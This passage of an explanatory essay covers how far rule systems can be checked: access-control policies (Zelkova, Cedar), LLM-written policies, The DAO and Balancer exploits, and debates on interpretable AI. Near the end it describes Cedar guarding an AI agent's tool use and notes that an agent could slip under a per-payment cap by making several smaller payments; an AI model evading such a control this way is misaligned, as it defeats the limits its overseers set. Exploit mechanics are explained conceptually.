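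Rudin's remedy suits tasks in which leaving something out reduces accuracy only slightly, but in XCON's task a single missing rule about regulators or cables could produce a computer that didn't work. The 1980 rewrite made the program smaller, but it soon grew back because DEC's products had so many special cases.

### From twenty rules to thousands

Even the longest rule list in these experiments is much shorter than those of systems in daily use. *RuleMatrix* (2018) describes a test of a visual display for a list of 20 rules, whereas XCON had 6,200 rules in 1987. Participants in the *RuleMatrix* test mostly answered correctly, but needed extra time when they had to search through and compare several rules.

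The 1980 version, R1, had 772 rules and took 1,056 steps to configure an average order. If a person needed one second per rule, as in the alien experiments, and had to scan every rule at every step, predicting one configuration would take more than 220 hours by a crude estimate. R1's division into subtasks would reduce this to a little over two hours, because the person would have only about eight rules to consider at each step.

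Mistakes would be a bigger problem than time. Piltaver's respondents classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time. A person who carried out each step that reliably would more likely than not have made an error after 29 steps, with over a thousand still to go. These steps are also harder than those in the experiments. Most participants only had to find the rule or branch that applied and read off the answer, whereas each of R1's rules changed the data that later rules depended on.

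Checking a general statement also gets harder as a model grows, because any rule might contain an exception. A person can check all 11 leaves of a small tree. Checking thousands of rules requires a program, which is guaranteed to find an answer only if the rule language is simple enough.

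## Access-control policies that a program can check in full

An access-control policy is a set of readable rules about who may do what to which resource, such as who may open a file or approve a payment. A large organization can have far more rules than anyone could reliably check by reading, and one mistake can expose its customers' data. But the people responsible usually have a clear question: can anyone get access who shouldn't have it? Whether a program can always answer that question depends on what the rules can express.

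### Commands that hand out rights

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied systems whose rules also govern how rights change. They represented the rights in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. The cell where a row and column meet lists the user's rights to the file, such as "read" or "own". Users have columns too, because one user can have rights over another. To change the table, a command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a short fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes one right, or creates or destroys one user or file.

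In one of their examples, anyone can create a file and becomes its owner, and an owner can give other users the right to read, write or execute the file. Suppose Sam creates a file and lets Joe read it. With so few commands, a short argument is enough to show that Joe can't pass this right on. Only an owner can give rights away, and no command makes anyone the owner of an existing file.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't contain it before. This is because the table can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. Each square of the tape becomes a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. The symbol in a square becomes a right that its user has over itself. The user under the machine's head has one more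 right, which stands for the machine's state.

Each entry in the machine's table then becomes a command. For example, the entry "in state A, if the cell holds 0, write 1, move right and go to state B" becomes a command that applies to a user who has the rights A and 0 and owns a second user. The command deletes A and 0, then gives the first user the right 1 and the second user the right B. Another version of the command creates a new user when the head reaches the end of the tape used so far. A user obtains the right that stands for the final state only if the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that could always determine whether any user can obtain a given right would also solve the halting problem.

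The unpredictability in this construction comes from repeatedly running simple, loop-free commands on a table that earlier commands have changed.

Whether a right can leak becomes decidable if every command consists of a single operation. A command then can't both create a user and give it a right, so new users all look alike and a leak never needs more than one of them. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, shows that the original analysis of this case wrongly assumed that deleting rights never matters, and gives a corrected proof.

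Few real systems meet this restriction. Even creating a file takes two operations, because the creator also has to become its owner. Harrison and colleagues thought their positive result gave little reason for optimism. The question is also decidable if commands can't create anything, but it is PSPACE-complete, so answering it could take impractically long. They advised designers to look for useful restricted cases or to prove things about individual systems. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder that same year described a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

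### Zelkova

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage. Its customers keep files in containers called buckets, and each bucket can have a policy. An AWS policy only determines whether a request succeeds. It is easier to analyze than Harrison's commands because answering a request doesn't change the policy or anyone's rights. A checker therefore has to consider every possible request, but not sequences of requests.

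A policy consists of statements that allow or deny certain people certain actions on certain files. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, the program AWS built to check such policies, and give an example from a university course:

- Allow everyone to read everything in the folder cs240.
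- Deny students the file cs240/Answer.pdf.

The author presumably wanted students to see the exam and only the teaching assistants to see the answers. Zelkova turns the policy into a formula, with *p* for the person, *a* for the action and *r* for the file. Slightly simplified, a request succeeds if both of these are true:

- *a* = read, and *r* is in cs240
- it is not the case that *a* = read, *p* = student and *r* = cs240/Answer.pdf

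To check whether outsiders can get in, we can add the condition that *p* is neither a student nor a teaching assistant, and give all the conditions to an SMT solver, a tool that programmers use to verify software. The solver finds that the conditions can all be true at once, for example if *p* is a stranger and *r* is the answer file. The first statement lets in everyone and the second blocks only students, so anyone else can read the answers. Students can also read any other file in the folder, such as a class roster.

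Customers can set an upper limit on what a policy allows without writing formulas. They write a second policy, for instance one that allows reading only from the university's own network, and Zelkova checks whether the first policy allows anything that the second doesn't. It also has built-in checks for common mistakes.

Zelkova can catch a policy mistake that is very hard to see by reading. A customer wants a message queue to accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". One version of the policy requires that the source equal "mytopic". Another adds the prefix ForAllValues, which changes the condition to "every source given equals mytopic". A request that gives no source satisfies the second version, because there is no source to break the rule. Anyone can therefore send messages to the queue, even though the second version seems at least as strict as the first. Zelkova correctly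 marks the second version as open to the world and the first as closed.

Policies can contain wildcards that stand for any string of characters, which makes Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete too. In practice, though, Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected questions about policies within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If they all run out of time, it returns "unknown".

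A solver's speed is still hard to predict. The AWS feature that blocks public access treats a bucket as public if the solvers don't finish in time. This keeps strangers out, but if a solver update slows down one query, legitimate users could lose access to a bucket whose policy hasn't changed. AWS therefore kept an older solver running alongside its successor, which was better on many queries but slower on some.

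In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022, Zelkova was generating about a billion solver queries a day. *A decade of mathematical certainty*, a 2026 Amazon Science review, reports billions of queries a day, but that figure covers all the services that Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group runs, including ones that analyze networks.

### Cedar

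AWS built Zelkova for a policy language that already had millions of users. It later designed a new language, Cedar, so that programs could analyze it from the start. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, illustrate it with an application for sharing task lists. Three of its policies, in plain English:

- Permit any user to create a list.
- Permit the owner of a list to do anything with it.
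- Forbid interns to create lists.

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy and no "forbid" policy applies to it. It therefore refuses an intern who tries to create a list, although the first policy applies to any user. Policies contain no general loops and can't change any data. The order in which Cedar considers them doesn't affect the result, so it doesn't need the kind of conflict resolution that decided the interest rate of the bank's new customer.

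A person can work out any single decision by going through the policies one by one. Cedar also reports which policies determined a decision, unless it refused the request because no policy permitted it.

The effect of adding a policy is also partly predictable, because a new "permit" can only add access and a new "forbid" can only remove it. XCON's maintainers did not have this assurance, since a new rule could stop an old one from running and so change almost anything about the result.

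But a person can easily misjudge how much access a new policy adds or removes. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application with a single policy. It lets users view their own photos, and also lets them view anyone's PNG and JPEG files that aren't private. A programmer splits it into three policies to make it more readable:

- Permit owners to view their photos.
- Permit anyone to view PNG and JPEG files.
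- Forbid anyone to view private files.

Owners can no longer see their own private photos under this version, because the third policy overrides the first, although the version looks equivalent to the original. A program that compares the two reports that the new one is less permissive. If the programmer drops the third policy and adds "unless the file is private" to the second, the program confirms that the corrected version is equivalent to the original for every possible request.

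Errors can also lead to surprising decisions because Cedar ignores any policy that causes one, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Suppose a policy forbids access to files whose "private" label is set, and somebody requests a file that has no such label. The policy causes an error, Cedar ignores it, and a "permit" policy may let the request through. To prevent this, Cedar has a validator that checks policies against a list of the labels each kind of object has. It rejects any policy that uses an optional label without first checking that the label is there.

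### What Cedar's designers proved

Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it has the properties its users rely on. Cedar refuses any request that a "forbid" policy applies to and any request that no policy permits. They also proved that policies which pass the validator can't cause certain kinds of error, such as comparing a number with a name. They found several bugs in the design while working on the proofs.

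A program called the symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas that a solver can check. The translation is sound, so if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists. It is also complete, so every counterexample the solver finds is a request that could occur. As of 2024, the designers had proved both properties only on paper, but AWS has since completed the proof in Lean.

The hardest part was keeping the formulas decidable. Teams in Cedar can belong to other teams, but two teams can't each belong to the other. A formula that begins "for every team" could express this restriction, but formulas of that kind can keep a solver running forever. Since any policy refers to only a limited number of users, teams and objects, the compiler adds the restriction only for the teams the policy mentions. This is enough to rule out impossible counterexamples, and it keeps the question decidable.

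They tested the compiler by rewriting the policies of three example applications and checking whether the old and new versions were equivalent. The median time for translation and solving together ranged from 45 to 134 milliseconds, depending on the application and on whether the rewrite contained a mistake. The policy sets were small, so these times are weak evidence of how long the checks would take for an organization with thousands of policies.

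The proofs cover the Lean model, but customers run a separate Rust program. The designers compare the two on huge numbers of random inputs, which had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes an alternative in which a program generates the enforcement code from the rules, along with a proof that the code matches the rules. This removes the need for such tests, but the rules must be written in a language even narrower than Cedar. AWS has also proved that the engine enforcing its older policy language is correct. According to Amazon Science, that engine handles a billion requests per second, and AWS also checked it against quadrillions of real decisions before replacing the old engine.

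### What Cedar's users give up

Rego, a rival language, gives its users much more freedom than Cedar does. It builds on Datalog, in which rules can use one another's conclusions. For example, two Datalog rules can define who is above whom in a company: a person's manager is above them, and so is anyone above that manager. The second rule applies repeatedly until it reaches the top. Cedar's users can't write such a definition and have to rely on its built-in hierarchy of groups. They also have only basic ways to search data and match text.

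Cutler and colleagues could still express two example policy sets that another company had published, modeled on Google Drive and GitHub. For the GitHub set, they had to assume that each repository has exactly one owner, which must be an organization, whereas the original allowed several owners and let individual users own repositories.

In return, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three applications in its designers' own tests. The designers also note that small changes to Datalog rules can cause surprising slowdowns. More importantly for an audit, no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether the two always give the same answers. The comparison that caught the mistake in the photo application therefore can't be guaranteed to work in a language with Datalog's full power.

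### Policies that language models write

Programmers increasingly let AI write their access-control policies, which makes automatic checks more useful. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave language models 375 descriptions of who should have access to what and asked for Cedar policies. They then used a solver to check each policy against a set of requirements, mainly ceilings, which limit what the policy may allow, and floors, which list what it must allow. Floors are needed as well as ceilings because a policy that refuses every request satisfies any ceiling.

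| Model | Valid Cedar | Meets the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Small model trained with feedback from the solver | 99.2% | 46.9% |

Nearly all the policies were readable and valid, but most did something they shouldn't. In one description, finance managers can make payments only during business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is using the company's network. The natural way to write the exception is a separate "permit" for managers on the company's network. But that also lets them pay invoices at midnight, because the new policy doesn't repeat the business-hours condition. Zhou and colleagues say such mistakes are hard to spot by reading.

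The trained model still succeeds less than half the time, even with the advantage of training examples from the same 44 subject areas as the test. Models do better when they can correct their mistakes. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) return each failed check to the model with instructions to tighten or loosen the policy. Their system eventually met every requirement in all 221 tasks of their benchmark, each of which came with a finished plan.

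### Knowing what to ask

In real organizations, somebody has to write that plan. Vatsa and colleagues use the example of a musician who wants her band to be able to download her new album. A programmer might give each user a role and permit downloads by anyone whose role is "band member", but then members of every band in the application could download the album. If the requirements use the same label, they don't distinguish one band from another either, so the policy will pass every check unless someone notices the problem when choosing the labels.

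To reduce this risk, Vatsa and colleagues break requirements into small pieces that a person or another model approves one at a time. Their system also requests a decision on cases that the original description left out. On a separate set of 200 tasks, its policies were equivalent to independently prepared ones in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. In the other 22 tasks, about one in nine, the system still didn't produce the intended policy.

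A program that checks whether a policy allows public access needs a definition of "public." *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* explains that one of Zelkova's criteria is whether the policy allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. A policy just under the limit passes this test, even if its author did not mean to admit all those addresses.

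AWS found that most customers would never write down what they wanted to check, so it built a service called Access Analyzer. The service uses Zelkova to work out who outside the customer's organization has access, and the customer decides whether that access is acceptable. Suppose a policy allows requests from networks A and B and from organization 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. The service reports three findings: network A has access, organization 2 has access, and network B has access when the request comes from organization 1.

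The second finding is slightly too broad, because organization 2 has no access through network B. AWS accepted this to keep the findings short and free of exceptions. A customer who has never heard of organization 2 can now spot the problem without thinking to ask about it. But the customer still has to recognize which findings show unwanted access, and findings of this kind cover only access from outside the customer's organization, not by people inside it.

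A Cedar check also doesn't cover how rights will change. In the task-list application, a solver can prove that only a list's owner, readers, editors and the administrators can see it, whoever those people are. But an owner can add the whole team of interns as readers, and then every intern can see the list even though no policy has changed. Whether a particular intern could ever get access depends on how the application lets people change the lists of readers and the teams. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, and Cedar avoids it by leaving those changes to the application.

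### Could such a language express general reasoning?

Cedar is predictable largely because its policies can't build on one another's conclusions, change data, repeat a step until a condition is met, or try different possibilities. A program that proves theorems or configures computers has to do at least some of these things, often for a number of steps that nobody knows in advance. Cedar policies could check some properties of a finished computer configuration but couldn't be used to find one.

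Rice's theorem applies to any language that can express every possible program, however readable the language is. A language for reasoning might not need that much power, but even much weaker languages can lack some guarantees. A Datalog program only draws conclusions from facts by applying rules repeatedly, and it always stops on a finite database. Yet no algorithm can decide, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether they always give the same results. Someone could still design a language that allows useful chains of reasoning and keeps a few important questions decidable, though it probably wouldn't suit every kind of problem.

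A program could also send Cedar a request, change some data depending on the decision, and then send another request. Such a program could carry out any computation, just as Harrison's simple commands can when they run repeatedly. The solver could still check each decision, but it couldn't determine what the whole program would eventually do.

AI developers use restricted languages to limit what a general-purpose AI agent may do. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions into Cedar policies. One language model drafts the policies, and automatic checks and a second model look for mistakes. Amazon sells a similar service that checks an agent's requests to use tools and data against a policy before allowing them. If every payment has to pass through such a check, a payment that the policy forbids will fail,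 even if nobody can follow the agent's reasoning.

Such a policy covers one request at a time. If it forbids payments above 1,000 dollars, an agent can still make ten payments of 900 dollars each. Cedar can't add them up because it keeps no record of earlier requests. The application could supply the day's total with each request, and the policy could then forbid any payment that would take the total above the limit. A solver could prove that the policy never allows such a payment, but only after someone had thought to limit the total.

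## Smart contracts, whose public and audited code still surprised its authors

Cedar can refuse a payment but can't make one, so a company also has to trust the application around it. A smart contract can do both. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and keep in agreement, and it holds digital money and pays it out according to its code. Anyone can look up every transaction the contract has processed and rerun it with the same result. In *The Limits of Code Deference*, Hinkes (2021) attributes smart contracts' appeal to this reliability, but he points out that a person who reads the code still has to infer what the computer will do.

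### The DAO

In 2016, more than 11,000 people put over $150 million into The DAO, according to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*. The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that used contracts instead of managers. Members would vote on which projects to support, and the code would pay those projects in ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's website explained how the fund was supposed to work, but members agreed that if the explanation and the program differed, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms".

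A member who wanted to leave could "split" from the fund. Slightly simplified, the code for this had three steps:

1. Move the member's share of the ether to a new fund.
2. Pay the member any reward they are owed.
3. Set the member's balance to zero.

These steps work as intended for a person with an ordinary account. But a member could be another contract. When a contract receives a payment, its code can run before the payer's code continues. The attacker's contract used the payment in step 2 to request another split. The DAO had not yet reached step 3, so its records still showed the full balance, and it moved the same amount of ether again. A member with a share of 100 ether who got ten splits this way would leave with 1,000.

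Programmers had warned about this kind of mistake. Peter Vessenes described it on June 10. Stephan Tual, one of the fund's creators, then wrote that The DAO was not at risk, as WithSecure (2016) recounts. On June 14, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that somebody had found the mistake in the code for The DAO's rewards. There seemed to be nothing to steal because the fund had not earned any rewards yet, but the split moved the investors' money in step 1, and even a tiny reward payment let the attacker interrupt the split.

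The developers had already written a fix that recorded each reward before paying it, but it would not have prevented the theft. On the second request, the program would have calculated a reward of zero and still sent a payment of zero, which is enough to run the recipient's code. A reviewer who checked only the new reward procedure would have found nothing wrong. The split was also safe as long as nothing interrupted it. The danger came from using the reward procedure and the split together, as with many of XCON's rules.

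On June 17 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $53 million and roughly a third of the fund. Fortune (2016) quotes an open letter whose writer, supposedly the attacker, calls the extra ether a reward for using a "feature" of the code and thanks The DAO for it. This argument is hard to answer if the code is the whole agreement, but in practice people judge a contract by what they think it is for. Hinkes doubts that any agreement can fully prevent users from suing over what a contract does.

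The code did guarantee a useful delay. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the thief could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days, because every new fund had to go through a waiting period. This gave people time to argue about what to do. In July most of the network switched to a version of the ledger that returned the ether to the investors. A minority kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

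### Programs that always stop

Before that, Buterin had proposed a smaller change that would make Ethereum's computers reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or the funds that had split from it. Within days, a post listed in Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) warned that this would open the whole network to attack. The computers would have to run a transaction to find out whether it withdrew that ether. An attacker could flood them with transactions that ran long calculations and tried to withdraw the ether only at the end. The attacker would pay nothing, because the network would reject them all.

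Gerard says in *The DAO* that the proposal could have worked only by solving the halting problem. This claim is too strong, because every Ethereum transaction stops. The sender pays for each step and sets a maximum in advance, and the network cancels any transaction that exceeds it. Running a transaction therefore always shows what it does, but running so many would have taken too long.

Anyone can also simulate a transaction on a private copy of the blockchain before sending it, which is very useful to someone with a particular transaction in mind, such as an attacker testing a plan. But a contract's authors have to consider every transaction that anyone might send. Suppose a contract offers ten operations, and a tester tries only 100 different amounts for each. That makes 1,000 choices at every step and 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of ten steps. A computer that tested a billion sequences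 per second would need about 30 trillion years. Ethereum stores amounts as numbers of up to 256 bits, so a single amount can have about 10<sup>77</sup> values.

The authors also can't know who will call their contract. The contract used to rob The DAO did not exist when the fund's code was published, so a tester looking for the attack by trial and error would have had to try programs that nobody had written yet.

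The limit also applies only to a single transaction. A contract keeps its records between transactions, and people can send as many as they like. Over many transactions, a contract can carry out any computation, as Harrison's simple commands can. Guaranteeing that each transaction stops therefore doesn't make it possible to decide, for every contract, whether some series of transactions could empty it.

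Authors can still rule out particular attacks for all callers at once. If The DAO had set the member's balance to zero before sending the money, a second request would have had no share to move, whatever the attacker's contract did. A program can search code for payments made before the matching change in the records. This search could produce false alarms, but nobody would have to predict what an attacker's contract might do.

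### Balancer

In 2016, Buterin advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into a contract until they had more experience and better tools. Developers had much more experience and much better tools by November 3, 2025, when attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer.

Balancer is an exchange made up of smart contracts. Each of its pools holds two or more kinds of token, and a formula determines how much of one token a customer must pay for another. People who deposit tokens receive shares in the pool, which are also tokens. The attackers mainly targeted pools for tokens with similar values, such as ether and tokens that represent ether earning interest.

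The mistake was in how these pools rounded. Contracts calculate in whole numbers of very small units. When a customer asked for a certain amount of a token, the pool multiplied the amount by an exchange rate and dropped any fraction. In one of the attacks, the rate was about 1.0581. A request for 17 units became 17.988, which the pool rounded down to 17. The pool therefore charged as if the customer were taking about 5% less than they really were. On a request for 17 million units, the same rounding changes the amount by only about one part in 19 million, which is far too little to be worth stealing.

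Balancer's programmers knew about the rounding. They wrote in a code comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal", and that there would be no error unless another part of the program replaced the usual conversion factors. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, explain that these factors originally adjusted only for the number of decimal places in each token. In July 2021, Balancer introduced a kind of pool whose factors also included exchange rates, which was the exception the programmers had noted. On September 20, 2021, it introduced the kind that later lost the most in the attack, so that code had been public for more than four years when the attack happened.

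Two other features made the mistake profitable. Customers could make a series of trades and settle the total at the end, so they could temporarily owe the pool shares they didn't have. They could also trade these shares for the pool's other tokens, and an attacker who did this on a large scale could shrink the pool's holdings until they were so small that the rounding mattered. Each underpriced trade then lowered the pool's calculated total value, and so the price of a share. After many such trades, the attacker could buy back the borrowed shares for much less than the tokens taken out at the start.

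Balancer's preliminary report, summarized in ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack*, also says that the rounding differences accumulated. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker repeated a group of three trades 25 times. If each round had lowered the calculated value by 5%, for example, 25 rounds would have lowered it by more than 70%. The attacker had simulated the trades beforehand to choose the best amounts. Someone with a specific plan could therefore calculate its result exactly, but nobody at Balancer knew there was such a plan to simulate.

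Estimates of the total loss range from about $120 million to $129 million, including money taken from projects that had copied Balancer's code. ForkLog reports that other organizations soon returned or froze some of the money. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reports that Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced in March 2026 that it was closing, although the exchange would continue.

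### What the auditors had checked

Four firms had audited parts of this version of Balancer. Three of them published statements after the attack: OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025). Together they give an unusually clear record of who looked at what:

| Audit | What it covered | What happened to the mistake |
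|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | Early pools and the vault that holds the tokens | The rounding was still harmless |
| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | A version without the mistake | The firm found similar rounding errors |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to one kind of pool and its mathematics | The dangerous pools were outside the audit |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Another kind of pool | The firm reported the rounding but could not tell how serious it was |
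| Certora, June–September 2022 | The pools that attackers later emptied | The firm proved properties that did not rule it out |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The same pools, without their mathematical library | The mistake was outside the audit |

OpenZeppelin finished its second audit ten days before Balancer added the pools that lost the most. Trail of Bits came closest to preventing the theft. In October 2021 it reported the weakness that attackers used four years later, but gave it an "undetermined severity" because it couldn't establish whether anyone could exploit the weakness in the pools under review. It recommended extensive fuzzing, in which a program tries huge numbers of random inputs and checks whether any breaks a stated rule.

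OpenZeppelin had noticed the general problem in an audit of an even earlier version of Balancer. It rated rounding errors against the pool as low severity but added that exploiting them might be profitable under extreme conditions. Both firms had therefore read the relevant kind of code and understood what it did, but they couldn't easily see whether a customer could create conditions in which an error of one unit was worth millions of dollars.

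Certora went beyond reading and testing the code by using a program, the Certora Prover, to check properties for every possible input, as Zelkova does for access policies. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reported that the code was correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two companies had written. Two of the rules were that customers' shares never add up to more than the recorded total and that nobody can create new shares without adding to the pool's assets, but the attacker didn't need to break either.

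After the attack, Certora named two properties that would have revealed the mistake:

- Trading one token for another and back again never leaves a customer with more than they started with.
- No customer's action ever lowers the value of a share.

Both properties are easy to state, and a depositor would probably have assumed they were true. Certora says it already checked properties of this kind for other clients. But choosing the right property might not have been enough. In 2022 the firm replaced the pool's mathematics with a simpler version to make the proofs manageable, and it now warns that this can hide small rounding errors. Even for Balancer's newer version, Certora could prove the property about trading back and forth only for a simplified pool.

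The industry's usual rule is that rounding should always favor the pool. Trail of Bits now considers this rule too weak to catch every problem that arises when a customer combines several operations. It advises developers to write down the required direction of rounding for each calculation, explain why it is right, and keep testing it as the code changes. The comment in Balancer's code did part of this, but a comment can't prevent a programmer from adding a pool that violates it.

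### Finding the cause

Certora's staff noticed the attack about half an hour after it began and understood its cause before three hours had passed. That was fast for a mistake that several teams of specialists had missed or underestimated for years. Certora's staff had the code and an exact record of the attacker's trades, so they no longer had to imagine which of countless sequences of trades might be dangerous.

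Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* that the attacker took $128.64 million in under 30 minutes. The record of the attack was public, so other people could copy the method, and BlockSec observed many later attacks. Balancer could not stop trading in its older pools because the period in which the code allowed a pause had expired. In some newer pools, an automatic system suspended trading and prevented most of the damage.

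Knowing the cause helped Certora and Balancer find other pools with the same weakness and move about $4.1 million out of pools that nobody had attacked yet, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*. Outside rescuers recovered another $3.9 million. StakeWise, which had issued some of the stolen tokens, separately recovered tokens worth about $19.7 million.

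### How much audits prevent

Audits do catch serious mistakes. In December 2024, Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* reported 21 problems in the next version of the Balancer exchange after six weeks of work. Three could have let someone empty the vault that holds the tokens for all the pools. Brener and colleagues say OpenZeppelin has found more than 700 serious vulnerabilities in its clients' code before release. A firm that sells audits has an interest in quoting such numbers, and nobody knows how many of these mistakes an attacker would have found. But a single mistake in a contract that holds enough money can cost more than many audits.

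Proofs can cover a small contract more completely. Zellic formally verified WETH, a 51-line contract that exchanges ether for tokens of equal value. Many other contracts depend on it, so an error in its accounting could affect all of them. Reading even such a simple contract is a poor substitute for proof, because the first known attack like the one on The DAO was on a contract of this type.

Much of the money stolen from blockchains is taken without exploiting mistakes in contracts. Trail of Bits found that the biggest thefts of 2021 resulted from stolen keys, tampered websites and poor access control. Halborn says that many of the largest attacks of 2025 also exploited weaknesses outside the blockchain. In the biggest, thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, about twelve times the Balancer loss. Trail of Bits classes that theft as a failure of operational security. An audit of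 contract code would not normally cover such weaknesses. According to Certora, rounding errors had cost the industry just over $100 million by April 2025. The attack on Balancer roughly doubled that total.

The share of losses that came from audited code is harder to determine because it depends on what counts as audited. Balancer counts if it is enough that auditors had examined the project, but not if someone must have checked this calculation, in these pools, for this kind of error. The share would also be weak evidence of how well audits work unless we knew how much money audited contracts hold. If they held 90% of the money and accounted for half of the losses, a dollar in them would be one-ninth as likely to be lost as a dollar elsewhere, though this might be partly because their owners are more careful in other ways.

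AI is making it easier to look for mistakes in contracts, as it has for Lean's kernel. Trail of Bits has released Slither-MCP, which lets language models use the firm's program for analyzing contract code. Such tools could help auditors test far more sequences of operations and suggest properties that nobody has thought to check. A mistake like Balancer's is now less likely to go unnoticed for four years, but attackers can use the same tools on the public code and may find the mistake first. Developers often can't change a contract after publishing it.

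## Proposals for advanced AI built from readable parts

Several teams of specialists read Balancer's code without realizing how much an attacker could steal, and a general AI would need far more code than an exchange like Balancer. Some researchers still want to build advanced AI out of parts that people can read. They object to neural networks because a network's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers that mean little to a reader. They propose using logical rules, ordinary program code, and probability models, which are diagrams of causes and effects with likelihoods attached. Other researchers reply that any such system powerful enough to matter would be about as hard to predict as a neural network.

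### Understanding every layer of a computer

John Wentworth, who coined the slogan that interpretability does not compose, argues from his own knowledge of computers. He knows how transistors work and how to wire them into a processor and memory. He can write machine code for that processor, a compiler from Python to machine code, and a Python program that trains a neural network. He understands each layer and how it builds on the one below, but not what goes on inside the trained network.

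Wentworth directs this argument at plans to make AI safe by dividing it into pieces small enough for people to check. One such plan is to hire ten thousand researchers and have each explain one small circuit in a network. Wentworth replies that he could watch every logic gate throughout a program's run and be sure that each one did nothing suspicious, yet still not know whether the program was malicious. As the number of pieces grows, more of the work is combining the explanations, which he considers an open research problem.

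He doesn't understand quite every part of his example, because training sets billions of numbers in the network and nobody knows what each one contributes. The five-state Turing machines support his claim better, since a person can understand all ten entries in a machine's table and still not know whether the machine will halt.

Critics accept that understanding the parts isn't enough, but say that people can choose to combine parts in ways that keep the whole understandable, and routinely do. Their examples include chip factories and the Linux kernel, an operating system core with tens of millions of lines of code. One skeptic doubts that people understand such systems well enough, because a rough picture of how something works gives no solid guarantee about what it will do. XCON supports both sides, since DEC's programmers could find and correct its mistakes for years but could never be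 sure that a correction hadn't caused another.

Wentworth agrees that a system with few components and clean connections between them is more likely to turn out well. One of his critics thinks people could build a powerful AI from parts they understand. The critic's main concern is that an equally powerful AI that nobody understands might be much easier to build.

### What a label guarantees

Wentworth's other argument is that the names in a model don't affect its calculations. In a well-known probability model with five nodes, the season affects the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks very easy to read, but the program that uses it would do the same calculations if the words were replaced with random strings. With other words, the same diagram could describe a person's sleep. The season affects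 the bedroom's temperature and how much the person exercises, both of these affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's work.

A node labeled "tree" might therefore respond to anything green. People would have to test it to find out, just as they would test a neuron that seemed to respond to trees. Wentworth concludes that models with labeled nodes are no more interpretable than neural networks. He suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are becoming more widely used than these models, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabeled neuron stands for.

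One critic imagined a program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. Anyone who reads it can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. Wentworth answered that he wouldn't call this program interpretable, because it doesn't actually detect trees. The critic meant the ability to predict the program's output for any picture from its rule, while Wentworth meant the ability to predict it from its name. Someone who read only the name would wrongly expect the program to detect bare trees. The "somebody is present" flag in the apartment with the robot vacuum was also misnamed, since it recorded movement in the entrance.

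Besides naming variables, engineers who build a model by hand can take the season from a calendar and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve, and decide what the program should do if the sensor breaks. A neural network might learn on its own to ignore a broken sensor, which would make it more robust, but it would be hard to say when it would do so. Wentworth thinks that even in hand-written programs, a variable can stop matching the thing it supposedly represents, and that many ordinary bugs arise this way. He grants that the problem is much worse in systems that generate their own structure. A logical or probabilistic system would have to learn most of its structure to do what neural networks do, because no one could write it all by hand.

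A researcher who works on programs that write programs defended readable models on other grounds. People have built decision trees that imitate neural networks, and a tree has a clear advantage over a network because anyone can trace its decisions back through its branches. This would help less with a tree that imitated a large language model, because the tree would be enormous. It would also use each word it produced as input for the next, so a person who had traced one word would have little idea how a long answer would end. The researcher replied that the same is true of any large software.

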